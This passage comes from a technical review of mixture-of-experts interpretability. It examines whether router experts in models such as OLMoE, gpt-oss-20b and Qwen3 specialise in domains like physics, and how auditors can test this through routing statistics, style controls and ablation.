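where $h_i(x)$ is the expert's router logit and $\tau_i(x)$ is the $K$-th highest logit among the other experts. The router selects the expert when the margin is positive. The method then estimates how much each active feature $f$ adds to the margin:

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^{\top}\, \nabla_x m_i(x).$$

Here $z_f$ is the strength of the feature, $d_f$ is its direction in the residual stream, and the gradient $\nabla_x m_i(x)$ describes how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state. Features rank highest if they support the expert much more on tokens the expert processes than on other tokens. The method assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the top 45 features for each expert.

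For every feature, the explainer, Claude Sonnet 5, then compares passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert with passages where the feature is active but the router does not select it. This contrast helps the explainer describe the context that leads to selection. It combines its findings into a single description.

Lasy and colleagues give the example of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Its description covers injuries ("bruised", "blister"), code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. An auditor who saw the electronics passages first might call it a physics expert and then be puzzled when it activates on a medical report.

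The researchers scored descriptions on more ordinary activity than Herbst and colleagues did. For each expert, the scorer was given 15 passages containing tokens the router had sent to that expert and 85 passages containing none. The 15% share roughly matches the 12.5% of tokens that an average expert processes in both models. The table gives the mean F1.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
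| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Pipeline of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels from Herbst and colleagues' pipeline were so narrow that they scored zero. RouterInterp did better on every layer tested, but its descriptions are far from complete. One version for gpt-oss-20b had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.47, which means that more than half of the passages the scorer matched to an expert's description did not involve that expert.

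Words capture only some of what the features contain, which is part of the problem. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier that used all active SAE features predicted each expert's selection with an F1 of 0.73. With only the strongest feature for each token, the F1 fell to 0.19. Selection therefore depends on many features at once, which is hard to convey in a short text. The scorer is probably not the problem, since on 150 test passages it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

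The evidence for unrelated uses, however, does not show how often each use occurs. Lasy and colleagues counted how many topic clusters an expert's 20 most predictive features fall into, and gave every feature equal weight. An expert that does one thing most of the time and ten other things rarely could get the same count as one that does all eleven equally often.

### How much of a layer's output comes from one expert

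A description of one expert is more useful if that expert accounts for much of what its layer does. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single expert does so in DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts per layer and selects six for each token. In some layers, the cosine similarity between the hidden state after adding only the expert with the highest routing weight and the hidden state after adding all six reached 0.95.

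That figure overstates the role of the top expert, because both vectors include the same residual stream. In the four-expert example, the hidden state before the layer is (3, 1). Adding only expert 3 gives (3.73, 1), and adding both selected experts gives (3.19, 2.08). The cosine between these vectors is 0.95. Without the shared hidden state, the contributions are (0.73, 0) and (0.19, 1.08), and their cosine is 0.17.

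An expert's effect on predictions is more informative. Chaudhari and colleagues found that perplexity rose by only about 5% when the model used one routed expert per layer instead of six. This could mean that predictions depend mostly on the top routed expert, that the other routed experts are largely redundant, or that predictions depend heavily on the two shared experts in each layer. Running the model with a single lower-ranked routed expert per layer would help to separate these explanations.

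Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoid the problem of the residual stream by training an SAE on the output of the MoE layer alone. Because that output is a weighted sum over experts, the strength of each active feature splits exactly into one part per expert plus a constant:

$$f = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\; w_f \cdot E_i(x) + b_f,$$

where $w_f$ is the direction that the SAE uses to detect the feature and $b_f$ is the constant. Leaving out negative parts, the largest contributor in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied 51% of a feature's strength on average. The highest routing weight averaged only 23%. A single expert can thus matter much more for a particular feature than its routing weight suggests.

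Each feature also tends to depend on the same experts across texts. In that layer, 62% of the roughly one million features had exactly one expert with an average share of at least 20%. Zhuo and colleagues then had a language model describe a sample of up to 2,000 such features for each expert. For most experts, the descriptions centred on a few themes, such as Java and Android code for one expert, web pages for another, and geography and weather for a third.

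### Whether the two accounts conflict

The short labels of Herbst and colleagues and the long descriptions from RouterInterp can both be right, because they cover different parts of an expert's activity. If all experts handled equal shares of the tokens, an OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the two million tokens in the labelling data. Its top 40 sequences contain at most 1,280 tokens. The label therefore describes what the expert does when it is most active, and the scorer tests the label on sequences chosen the same way. If the expert closes LaTeX braces in those sequences and does something else where its contributions are smaller, a label that mentions only the braces can still score perfectly.

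The scores are not comparable either, partly because F1 depends on the proportion of positive examples. With ten positive and ten negative examples, answering "active" every time gives an F1 of 0.67. A scorer that used a label to accept 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones would have an F1 of 0.90 on that set, but 0.73 on a set with 15 positive and 85 negative examples. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer, which rejected matches based only on a shared word or broad topic.

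The results of Zhuo and colleagues fall between the two accounts. The experts they studied have several themes, but few enough to recognize at a glance. Zhuo and colleagues looked at what experts add to the output, while Lasy and colleagues looked at what leads the router to select them. An expert could receive many kinds of text and still contribute strongly to only a few themes. The models and layers also differ, and Zhuo and colleagues judged the themes from word clouds rather than by counting clusters. An auditor could settle the question for a particular expert by measuring its contribution norm separately for each use in the longer description.

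An auditor may be able to resolve some of the ambiguity by following a token through several layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, a study of six MoE architectures, reports that individual experts mix meanings but the sequence of experts a token passes through is more coherent. A colon, for instance, takes different paths in a clock time and in a line of Python code. A description of a path, such as one for physics, might therefore be more accurate than a description of any one expert on it.

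### What the label "physics" supports

None of the labels that Herbst and colleagues generated covers physics alone. The closest are the labels for expert 17 in layer 4 of OLMoE, "Technical terms in mathematics, computer science, and physics contexts", and for expert 54 in layer 4 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which names the same three subjects. An auditor who shortened either label to "physics" would mistakenly flag the expert's normal activity on a proof or a computer program.

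Even an accurate label, such as "physics", only describes the text on which an expert contributes most. It doesn't show that the expert stores knowledge of physics or that the model needs the expert to answer a physics question. Before relying on the label, an auditor should test it on passages from the whole range of the expert's activity, including weak activity, and add any other uses they find. Including physics passages on which the expert is inactive also helps, because they show how much of the subject the expert doesn't cover.

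Ablation, or switching an expert off, tests whether the model needs it. Herbst and colleagues call their attribution test causal, but they computed the scores from normal runs of the model without switching anything off. Direct attribution measures only what an expert's output contributes directly to the final prediction. Later layers may cancel that contribution or turn a small one into a large effect. Two experts may also promote the same word, so both score high even though the model could do without either one. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablations.

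The gap between attribution and ablation is probably smallest in the last layer, because no later layer's output can change in response. The last layer is also the only place where Engmann and colleagues found that a routing statistic predicted the effect of removing an expert. In OLMoE, an ablation in the last layer moved the residual stream about 40 times as far as one in the early layers. The evidence for the LaTeX expert in that layer may therefore be easier to confirm than the evidence for the technical-terms expert in layer 4.

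*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that switching off one expert reduced the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was among the largest effects in the study, so it isn't typical.

Researchers can also test experts by activating them on inputs for which the router might not have selected them. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) identified the experts in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B to which the router most often sends words about religion. They then forced the router to select these experts on neutral prompts. At a weight typical of a top-ranked expert, religious words became about 3.5 times as likely, while random experts had no such effect. For a second list of religious words, the increase at that weight was not statistically significant.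 This kind of test can show that experts push a model toward a subject, but an ablation is still required to find out whether the model needs them.

An ablation with no effect is also ambiguous, because other experts may have compensated for the missing one. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) deals with this by simultaneously switching off all the experts it links to a question, up to 25. It then counts how many previously correct answers become wrong and compares that with the count when a random set of the same size is switched off. The equivalent test for a supposed physics expert would be to ablate it together with every other expert whose description includes physics.

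## Which experts a domain such as physics uses

An auditor can also start from a domain, running physics texts through a model and recording which experts the router selects. If ordinary training had produced a physics expert, the router would select it for most physics tokens and for few others. Studies conflict on whether this happens, partly because they use different measures and define domains differently.

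### Measuring a preference for a domain

An expert's activity on physics means little without its base rate, so Lasy and colleagues compare the expert's tokens with the whole corpus. Their routing preference of expert $e$ for domain $d$ is

$$\frac{p(d\mid e)}{p(d)}=\frac{p(e\mid d)}{p(e)}.$$

The left side is the domain's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, it equals the right side, which is the share of the domain's tokens that reach the expert divided by the share of all tokens that do. A value of 1 means the domain's tokens reach the expert at the same rate as tokens overall.

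An average expert in OLMoE processes 12.5% of all tokens. If it processed 50% of physics tokens, its preference for physics would be 4, and if it processed all of them, 8. For an expert with an average load, the maximum preference is $N/K$, the number of experts divided by the number selected for each token. This maximum is 64 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 4 in Mistral AI's Mixtral, which selects two of eight experts. In a model with few, heavily used experts, even an expert that processed every physics token would therefore show only a modest preference.

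### Early reports and a recent repeat

Early reports disagreed about whether different domains use different experts. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) found in *Mixtral of Experts* that Mixtral used its experts in nearly the same proportions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Tokens with a similar role, such as the indentation in code, often went to the same expert. The OpenMoE report of the same year found that routing depended on the token's identity, whatever its context. *OLMoE* (2024) then described strong specialization by domain. One expert in the model's first layer processed nearly all tokens from arXiv, while general web text was spread much more evenly across experts.

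The *OLMoE* report suggests that Mixtral lacks such preferences because its experts all started as copies of one dense model. The report also shows how a preference for scientific text can arise without a physics expert. Expert 4 in layer 7 is more active on arXiv papers and code than on books. The tokens that most consistently reach it include "sq" and "intensity", and the tokens that tend to come next include "GHz" and "cm". It seems to handle measurements, which are common in both physics papers and property listings.

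Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including arXiv, GitHub and PubMed. In the three layers they examined, most preferences were close to or below 1, but a few experts had high values for arXiv or GitHub. The researchers conclude that experts don't correspond to whole sources of text, which fits their view that each expert handles several unrelated topics.

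This result doesn't rule out a few experts that strongly prefer one domain. With 32 experts and 16 sources, each layer has 512 expert-source pairs, so ten strong preferences would make up about 2% of them. But the peaks on arXiv don't show that an expert specializes in physics, because arXiv also covers mathematics and computer science, and most of its papers are written in LaTeX.

### Experts that serve every subject

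*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) studies groups of experts rather than single ones. Its method, CommitteeAudit, measures how much routing mass a group receives in each subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from physics to law. Wang and colleagues report that a small group, which they call a standing committee, receives most of the routing mass in every subject, and that experts outside it are somewhat sensitive to the domain.

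A committee of this kind could mislead an auditor who ranks experts by how much the model uses them on physics. The table shows invented numbers for a layer of 64 experts.

| Experts | Routing mass on physics | Routing mass on all text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of eight | 56% | 55% | 1.02 |
| Expert 40 | 3% | 0.6% | 5 |
| Other 55 experts | 41% | 44.4% | 0.92 |

The average committee member receives 7% of the routing mass on physics, more than twice as much as expert 40, but only expert 40 is noticeably more active on physics than elsewhere. An auditor should therefore rank experts by the ratio of their activity on physics to their activity elsewhere, while remembering that the committee may also do much of the computation on physics text.

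The exam format may account for part of the committee's size. Wang and colleagues point out that MMLU questions have fewer than 100 tokens and that the datasets in such studies may share a common structure. In MMLU, physics and law questions both consist of a short text and four lettered answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that the neurons that contribute most differ considerably between multiple-choice questions and free-form text. A committee measured on ordinary physics papers and legal documents might be smaller.

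The router usually spreads its weight across the experts it selects for a token. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) examined three models that process both images and text. In all three, the top-ranked expert received at most half of the routing weight on average. The distribution was similar across medicine, mathematics and satellite images, and differed more between images and text.

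### Why similar texts reach similar experts

Wang and colleagues argue that domain preferences come from the model's hidden states and not from the router itself. The router is linear, so if $R$ is its matrix, the logits of two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ differ by $R(h_i-h_j)$. The distance between the hidden states limits how large this difference can be:

$$\lVert Rh_i-Rh_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert \;+\; \lVert R(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert.$$

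Here $\Pi$ keeps the main directions of the hidden states, those that account for most of their size, and $I-\Pi$ keeps the rest. The factor $\lVert R\Pi\rVert$ is the most that the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. The proof splits $h_i-h_j$ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality. In practice the last term is small, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar logits.

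Suppose that the router stretches vectors by a factor of at most 5, the last term is zero, and two hidden states are 0.1 apart. Their logit vectors are then at most 0.5 apart, so the gap between any two logits can differ by at most about 0.71. In the worked example of the four-expert layer, the lowest selected logit was 1.0 and the highest unselected one was 0. Because that gap of 1.0 is larger than 0.71, both tokens would go to the same two experts. If the gap had been 0.01, a tiny difference between the hidden states could have changed the selection.

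The router's lower-ranked selections change more easily than its top one. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. An auditor can therefore put more trust in an expert that the router often ranks first for physics text than in one that it often ranks last among those selected.

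Very different hidden states can produce the same logits, so the bound doesn't work in reverse. The router of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 256 logits, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,792 independent directions without affecting the logits. In five models, Wang and colleagues found that tokens with similar hidden states had similar logits, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. An expert may therefore receive both physics and poetry even if the model represents the two quite differently.

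The same account explains why researchers find domain preferences. Wang and colleagues compared 100 texts from the general web with 100 mathematical texts. Two texts from the same collection had more similar hidden states than two from different collections, and texts with similar hidden states tended to use similar experts. By this reasoning, physics will have its own experts only if the model represents physics text differently from other text, along directions that affect routing.

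Context affects routing more in later layers. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in an everyday text as in a text about coding, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. This contradicts the OpenMoE finding, and Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE was not trained for long enough. So a word such as "field" is more likely to take a route specific to physics once attention has brought in information from the surrounding text.

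### How load balancing can hide a subject

Load balancing affects which directions the router uses. Wang and colleagues describe the hidden states in a batch as

$$h_i=\mu+\xi_i,$$

where $\mu$ is what all the tokens have in common and the $\xi_i$ are their individual differences, which average to zero. Suppose that the logits are small. The softmax score of each of $N$ experts is then roughly $1/N$ plus $1/N$ times the amount by which its logit exceeds the average. When these scores are averaged over the batch, the individual differences cancel and only $R\mu$ remains. The load is therefore balanced if $R\mu$ adds the same number to every expert's logit, which leaves the selection unchanged.

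For example, if $\mu$ adds 0.4 to the first of four logits and nothing to the others, the average scores are about 0.325 for the first expert and 0.225 for each of the rest. A load-balancing term penalizes this difference until $\mu$ no longer raises the first expert's logit above the others.

If a batch contains only physics, $\mu$ includes whatever distinguishes physics from other text, so the router learns to ignore it. If the batch also contains law, recipes and code, that information is part of the individual differences and can influence routing. This may explain why Qiu and colleagues found domain patterns only when they balanced the load over larger and more varied batches.

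The derivation assumes a router trained only to balance its load. In real training, the router must also help predict text, so Wang and colleagues expect it to weaken shared directions rather than ignore them. They observed this in gpt-oss-20b, where tokens' hidden states became more alike in deeper layers but the router's outputs did not. They didn't observe it in Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its load without an auxiliary loss term. But Trinity was also trained with a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

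Training without load balancing wouldn't guarantee a physics expert either. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes a model whose experts come from separate networks for mathematics, code and Wikipedia, plus a general one. Without load balancing, the mathematics expert dominated in every domain and the routing probability of the code expert fell to zero. Adding load balancing spread tokens more evenly, which kept the code expert in use but made the domains harder to tell apart by their routing.

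### Prompts, answers and late layers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether MoE models route the same content to the same experts. They recorded how three MoE models routed 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of selections in a layer. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either. For instance, two sets of 40 experts with 30 in common overlap by 30/50, or 60%.

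The experts used for solutions to the same problem written by different models overlapped by only about 60%. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different problems, and higher for its repeated solutions to the same problem. The way a model writes a solution thus seems to affect routing about as strongly as the choice of problem. If an auditor builds a physics baseline from textbooks, the monitored model's own answers about physics may use partly different experts.

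The 60% figure doesn't rule out experts for whole domains, because every problem was in mathematics. Experts used for mathematics in general would appear in both sets of any pair. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets that each contain 60% of a layer's experts would overlap by about 43%, and two that each contain 80% would overlap by about 67%.

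In another test, Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, an MoE model trained to follow instructions, pairs of related prompts. One pair asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, another for different concepts in the same style, and a third for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Routing on the prompts was nearly identical within each pair. During the answers, it stayed similar for some pairs but diverged sharply for others, and the prompts did not indicate which pairs would diverge. Measuring a physics preference only on exam questions may therefore miss the experts the model uses while working out an answer.

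In late layers, prompts on different subjects can use almost the same experts. This happened in gpt-oss-20b with a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Their routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. To test how general this was, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in up to two of the last layers, choosing those most used on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's loss rose by less than 10% on prompts from four topics, but it rose substantially when the text included answers.

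The researchers suspect that this happens because gpt-oss-20b begins its answers in much the same way, often with a phrase like "We need to". Its last layers would then be preparing the same opening whatever the prompt is about. ERNIE-4.5, which does not reason before it answers, showed no comparable collapse. The *OLMoE* report also found that routing in later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read. On a physics prompt, the choice of experts in late layers may therefore depend more on the answer's first words than on the subject.

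### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to reconcile domain preferences with experts that serve many domains. They scored neurons in six models by the size of each neuron's contribution, using chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. All but code appeared both as multiple-choice questions and as free-form text, which made nine groups of 128 documents. The researchers used half of each group to find its top neurons and the other half to check them.

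Top neurons overlap more within a group than between groups, but part of this difference could arise because samples in a group use the same experts. To test this, the researchers took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer and calculated the overlap expected if each expert kept its number of top neurons but those neurons were chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so samples from one group share particular neurons as well as experts. Much of the difference between groups also remained for tokens that occur in all of them, so vocabulary alone does not explain it.

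The domain neurons are concentrated in certain experts. Zhou and colleagues measured this using exclusive neurons, which belong to only one group's top set. An expert is enriched for a group if the group's share of exclusive neurons is significantly higher in that expert than in the whole layer. If mathematics accounted for 10% of these neurons in the layer and 30% in one expert, the ratio of the two shares would be 3. The table shows how many experts were enriched for an average group, how many of the group's exclusive neurons those experts held, and how much larger the experts' share of selections was on their own group than on the others.

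| Model | Enriched experts | Share of exclusive neurons | Extra share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 83.1% | 26.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6% | 83.0% | 19.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4% | 83.4% | 20.7 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1% | 83.3% | 19.6 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3% | 66.4% | 3.7 points |
| OLMoE | 17.5% | 72.4% | 13.5 points |

In most of these models, the router clearly favors the enriched experts for text from their own domain, even though these experts also hold neurons for other domains. The selection of an expert can therefore be useful evidence of a text's domain, even if the expert is not reserved for that domain.

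Some of the link between neurons and routing comes from the method itself, because a neuron's score includes the routing weight and grows with the number of tokens its expert processes. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often the router used each expert, the typical correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38 but remained positive in every model.

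Physics was not among the nine groups. It shares notation and vocabulary with mathematics, so its neurons might overlap with those for mathematics more than the figures for medicine or Chinese text suggest.

### Does strengthening physics experts help with physics?

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, argue that experts for particular domains do exist. They first estimate which tokens in a domain's questions matter most to the model's predictions, and call these domain-specific. Each expert's score is then

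$$g(e)=p(e\mid d)\,\bigl[\,p(\text{specific}\mid e)-p(\text{common}\mid e)\,\bigr],$$

which is how often the expert is active on the domain times the difference between its shares of specific and common tokens. The researchers multiply the router's weights for the highest-scoring experts, so that those experts have more influence. In all ten models they tested, strengthening a single expert in this way improved results on a sample of mathematics questions.

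They also strengthened about 1% of experts for physics. The table shows the percentage of physics questions answered correctly on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond.

| Model | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 78.1 | 80.0 | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4 | 82.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 58.7 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
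| gpt-oss-20b | 62.0 | 65.7 | 62.8 | 80.2 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but some of the gains are very small. GPQA Diamond has 86 physics questions, so the gain for gpt-oss-120b is one more correct answer. The gain for gpt-oss-20b is 15 more correct answers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The results still don't show that the strengthened experts are specific to physics. The score uses only text from the chosen domain, so an expert that is equally active on chemistry or law could score just as high. The score can also favour rarely used experts. If 40% of the tokens for each of two experts are specific, the bracket equals −0.2 for both, so one that is active on 30% of tokens scores −0.06, while one that is active on 1% scores −0.002 and ranks higher.

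Do and colleagues' experiments with gpt-oss-20b on biology questions raise further doubts. The unchanged model scored 76.4%. Multiplying the weights of the 20 highest-scoring experts by 5 raised this to 78.7%, but strengthening only the top five lowered it to 73.6%, and only the top ten to 73.3%. If the expert scores identified the most important biology experts, strengthening the top few should have helped most. Multiplying the weights of the 20 experts by 0.1 also raised accuracy slightly, to 77.0%. Gains of a few points may therefore come from disturbing the routing in general. Strengthening random experts would help test this.

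### Why the findings differ

The conflicting results partly reflect differences between models. Mixtral has few experts, so each must process a large share of all text, and they probably began as copies of one network. OLMoE has eight times as many experts per layer, and its developers trained it from scratch. But the number of experts can't explain everything. gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE both send an average expert 12.5% of tokens, yet the study of gpt-oss-20b emphasizes how weak most preferences are, while the *OLMoE* report emphasizes the strongest ones, and both descriptions could apply to the same model.

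Domain preferences also vary by layer, so studies that average over all layers, or look only at the first and last, may miss preferences in between. Herbst and colleagues found semantic experts mostly in middle and late layers, although the arXiv expert in OLMoE's first layer shows that a preference can appear earlier.

How a domain is defined probably matters most. An arXiv paper differs from a web page in subject, vocabulary, typesetting and style, and any of these differences can change the model's hidden states. Physics and chemistry questions in MMLU, by contrast, differ mainly in subject. The strongest preferences in these studies involve domains with a distinctive form, such as arXiv papers, and the clearest evidence for experts that all subjects share comes from questions with a uniform format. Routing may therefore distinguish a physics paper from a novel much better than a physics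 question from a chemistry question.

### What to expect when looking for an unplanned physics expert

An auditor of an ordinarily trained model will probably find a group of experts that are more active on physics than on other text. The group may be large. The average of 17.5% enriched experts in OLMoE is about 11 of the 64 experts in each layer, or about 180 across its 16 layers. A narrower subject such as physics might have fewer, and many of them would probably also be more active on mathematics, engineering or code.

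Experts are likely to be less specialized by domain in a model whose developers balanced the load across experts over small batches or built the experts from a dense model. The auditor may then find no useful group of physics experts, so it makes sense to check how the developers trained the model before spending much time on the search.

The choice of text also affects which experts the auditor finds. An auditor who used only physics papers would pick out experts for LaTeX and units, and one who used only exam questions would pick out experts for multiple-choice formats. A better sample would include physics in plain language, answers the model wrote, and comparison texts on other subjects in the same formats. Chemistry and engineering texts are especially useful for comparison because they are most easily mistaken for physics.

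Once the auditor has found a group of experts, later training may leave it mostly intact. After 1% of OLMoE's pre-training, up to about 60% of its expert selections already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% by chance. The *OLMoE* report also found that the overall pattern of expert use stayed about the same after fine-tuning. Even if the same experts stay active, the neurons that matter inside them can still change.

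None of these studies found an emergent expert that was active almost only on physics. An auditor who sees activity in a physics group therefore has reason to examine the text more closely, but can't conclude from that activity alone that the text is about physics.

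## Telling a specialised expert from one that only looks specialised

When the router selects an expert far more often on physics than on other text, this correlation does not prove that the expert specialises in physics. It could come from a small sample or from the equations in physics papers, and the model might answer physics questions just as well without the expert. Four tests can rule out these possibilities: comparing rates, matching the style of texts, ablation and fine-tuning. The first two require only recorded activity, while the others require altering the model, so it makes sense to start with the first two.

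### Comparing the expert with its layer

The routing preference compares an expert's activity on one domain with its activity on all text, so someone has to choose the domain first. Herbst and colleagues instead took their categories from the model's vocabulary by applying k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to the token vectors in the unembedding matrix. The groups are very broad with 10 clusters but much narrower with 5,000, where one cluster consists of little more than "bee", "bees" and "honey".

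For expert $i$, let $P_i(c)$ be the share of its tokens that belong to cluster $c$, and let $Q(c)$ be the average of that share over all experts in the layer. The specialization score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

$$S_i=\tfrac12 D(P_i\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_i+Q),$$

where $D(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}$. A score of 0 means that the expert handles the same mix of tokens as its layer, and a score of 1 means that the two have no clusters in common.

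Suppose there are only two clusters, physics terms and everything else. Physics terms make up 50% of the expert's tokens and 10% of the layer's, so $M$ is 30% physics terms and 70% everything else. The two divergences are 0.13 and 0.17, and the score is 0.15. An expert with five times the usual share of physics terms can therefore still have a fairly low score.

The scores of rarely used experts need correcting. An expert that has processed 200 tokens can't cover 5,000 clusters, so it would score high even if the router had sent it tokens at random. Herbst and colleagues calculate the expected score of a hypothetical expert that receives the same number of tokens, drawn at random from the layer's average distribution, and subtract it from the real expert's score.

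Each expert received an input score, based on the tokens the router sends to it, and an output score, based on the tokens it promotes according to the logit lens. On a million tokens, the output scores in OLMoE rose sharply in late layers and were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The table gives the scores of three experts whose labels appeared earlier.

| Expert in OLMoE | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 |
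|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX braces (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Letter sequences in names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert receives nearly the same mix of tokens as the other experts in its layer but promotes a very narrow set of output tokens. An auditor who scored only its input would miss this specialisation.

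Herbst and colleagues take the gap in scores between narrow and broad clusters as support for their view that experts are task specialists. The measure produces part of this gap, because dividing a cluster into smaller ones can raise the divergence but never lower it. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its existence. If one of the broad clusters were physics, an expert that promoted all physics terms in their usual proportions would score about the same with narrow clusters as with broad ones. The LaTeX expert's output score, however, is seven times as high with narrow clusters.

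The input score can also miss an expert that specialises in physics. The clusters group tokens regardless of context, so "field" counts the same in a physics paper and in a report on farming. Most tokens in a physics text are ordinary words, so an expert that processed every token in such texts might have an unremarkable score. An auditor should therefore also compare the expert's activity on texts with known subjects.

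### Separating the subject from the style

An expert can look specialised in physics when it is responding to the style of the text. In an invented example, the router selects an expert for 10% of all tokens but 50% of physics tokens, a preference of 5 for physics. Half of the physics sample is equations. The auditor then counts equations and prose separately, both in the physics sample and in economics papers.

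| Subject | Selected on equations | Selected on prose | Equations as a share of the text | Selected on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Economics | 90% | 9% | 20% | 25% |

This expert specialises in notation. The router selects it about equally often for equations in both subjects, and hardly more often for physics prose than for economics prose. If the physics sample had the same share of equations as the economics papers, the router would select the expert for 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of physics tokens, compared with 25% for economics. A monitor that relied on this expert would raise alarms about economics papers and could miss a conversation about physics in plain language.

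If the expert instead processed 90% of equations in physics but only 10% in economics, notation alone couldn't explain the difference. The expert might really specialise in the equations of physics.

Real experts can mislead in similar ways. Herbst and colleagues think the LaTeX expert tracks the structure of formulas rather than their subject, but physics papers are full of the formulas that activate it. Their explainer also wrongly described expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B as handling philosophical, legal or logical propositions, based on examples that mentioned Murphy's law and Socrates. The expert was active on explanations and causal reasoning about any topic, so it might well show a preference for physics textbooks, which contain many explanations.

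An expert that seems to specialise in physics may be responding to equations rather than the subject. To check this, an auditor needs texts on physics and on another subject, each with and without equations. The auditor also needs texts with and without the format of exam questions, since that format changes which neurons contribute most. As another control, Zhou and colleagues compared domains only on tokens that all of them contain. Translations can also help, because they change the wording and keep the subject. If an expert is active on an English explanation of gravity but not on its Spanish translation, it may be responding to the language.

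An auditor can control for too much. Words such as "neutron" are part of physics, so a comparison that removed everything distinctive about physics text would remove the subject too. The auditor should decide which features count as style before looking at the results.

### Switching the expert off

An expert can have a real preference for physics and still contribute nothing that the model needs, which only an ablation can reveal.

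Different ways of switching an expert off measure different things. Engmann and colleagues let the router select experts as usual, then replaced one expert's output with zero, which shows what that expert added. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* lowered the expert's logit to the minimum in its layer, so that the router selected another expert instead. This shows how well the layer works without the original expert. In the worked four-expert example, lowering expert 3's logit this way would bring in expert 4 and raise the weight of expert 1 from 0.27 to 0.73.

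Ablation takes much longer than reading a log, so a routing statistic that predicted the result of ablation would save a lot of work. In the audit by Engmann and colleagues, the usual statistics did not predict it in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The highest- and lowest-ranked active experts differed in their effect on the loss by an average of less than 0.23 standard deviations in every combination of statistic, layer and model. None of the differences was significant on both tests after correction for multiple comparisons.

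To check that their experiment could detect a real effect, Engmann and colleagues repeated it with the routing weight at the token itself. In the last layer of OLMoE, the difference was 0.231 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.0013. But a second, rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01, which weakens the check. They had dismissed a result for the spread of activations because of the same kind of disagreement between tests.

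The audit's margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction, so small effects remain possible. The audit removed only one expert at one position, whereas developers who shrink a model remove experts everywhere and then retrain it, so the results don't show that such methods fail. All three models activate only 6.7% to 12.5% of their routed experts per token, and routing statistics might work better in models with less redundancy, such as Mixtral.

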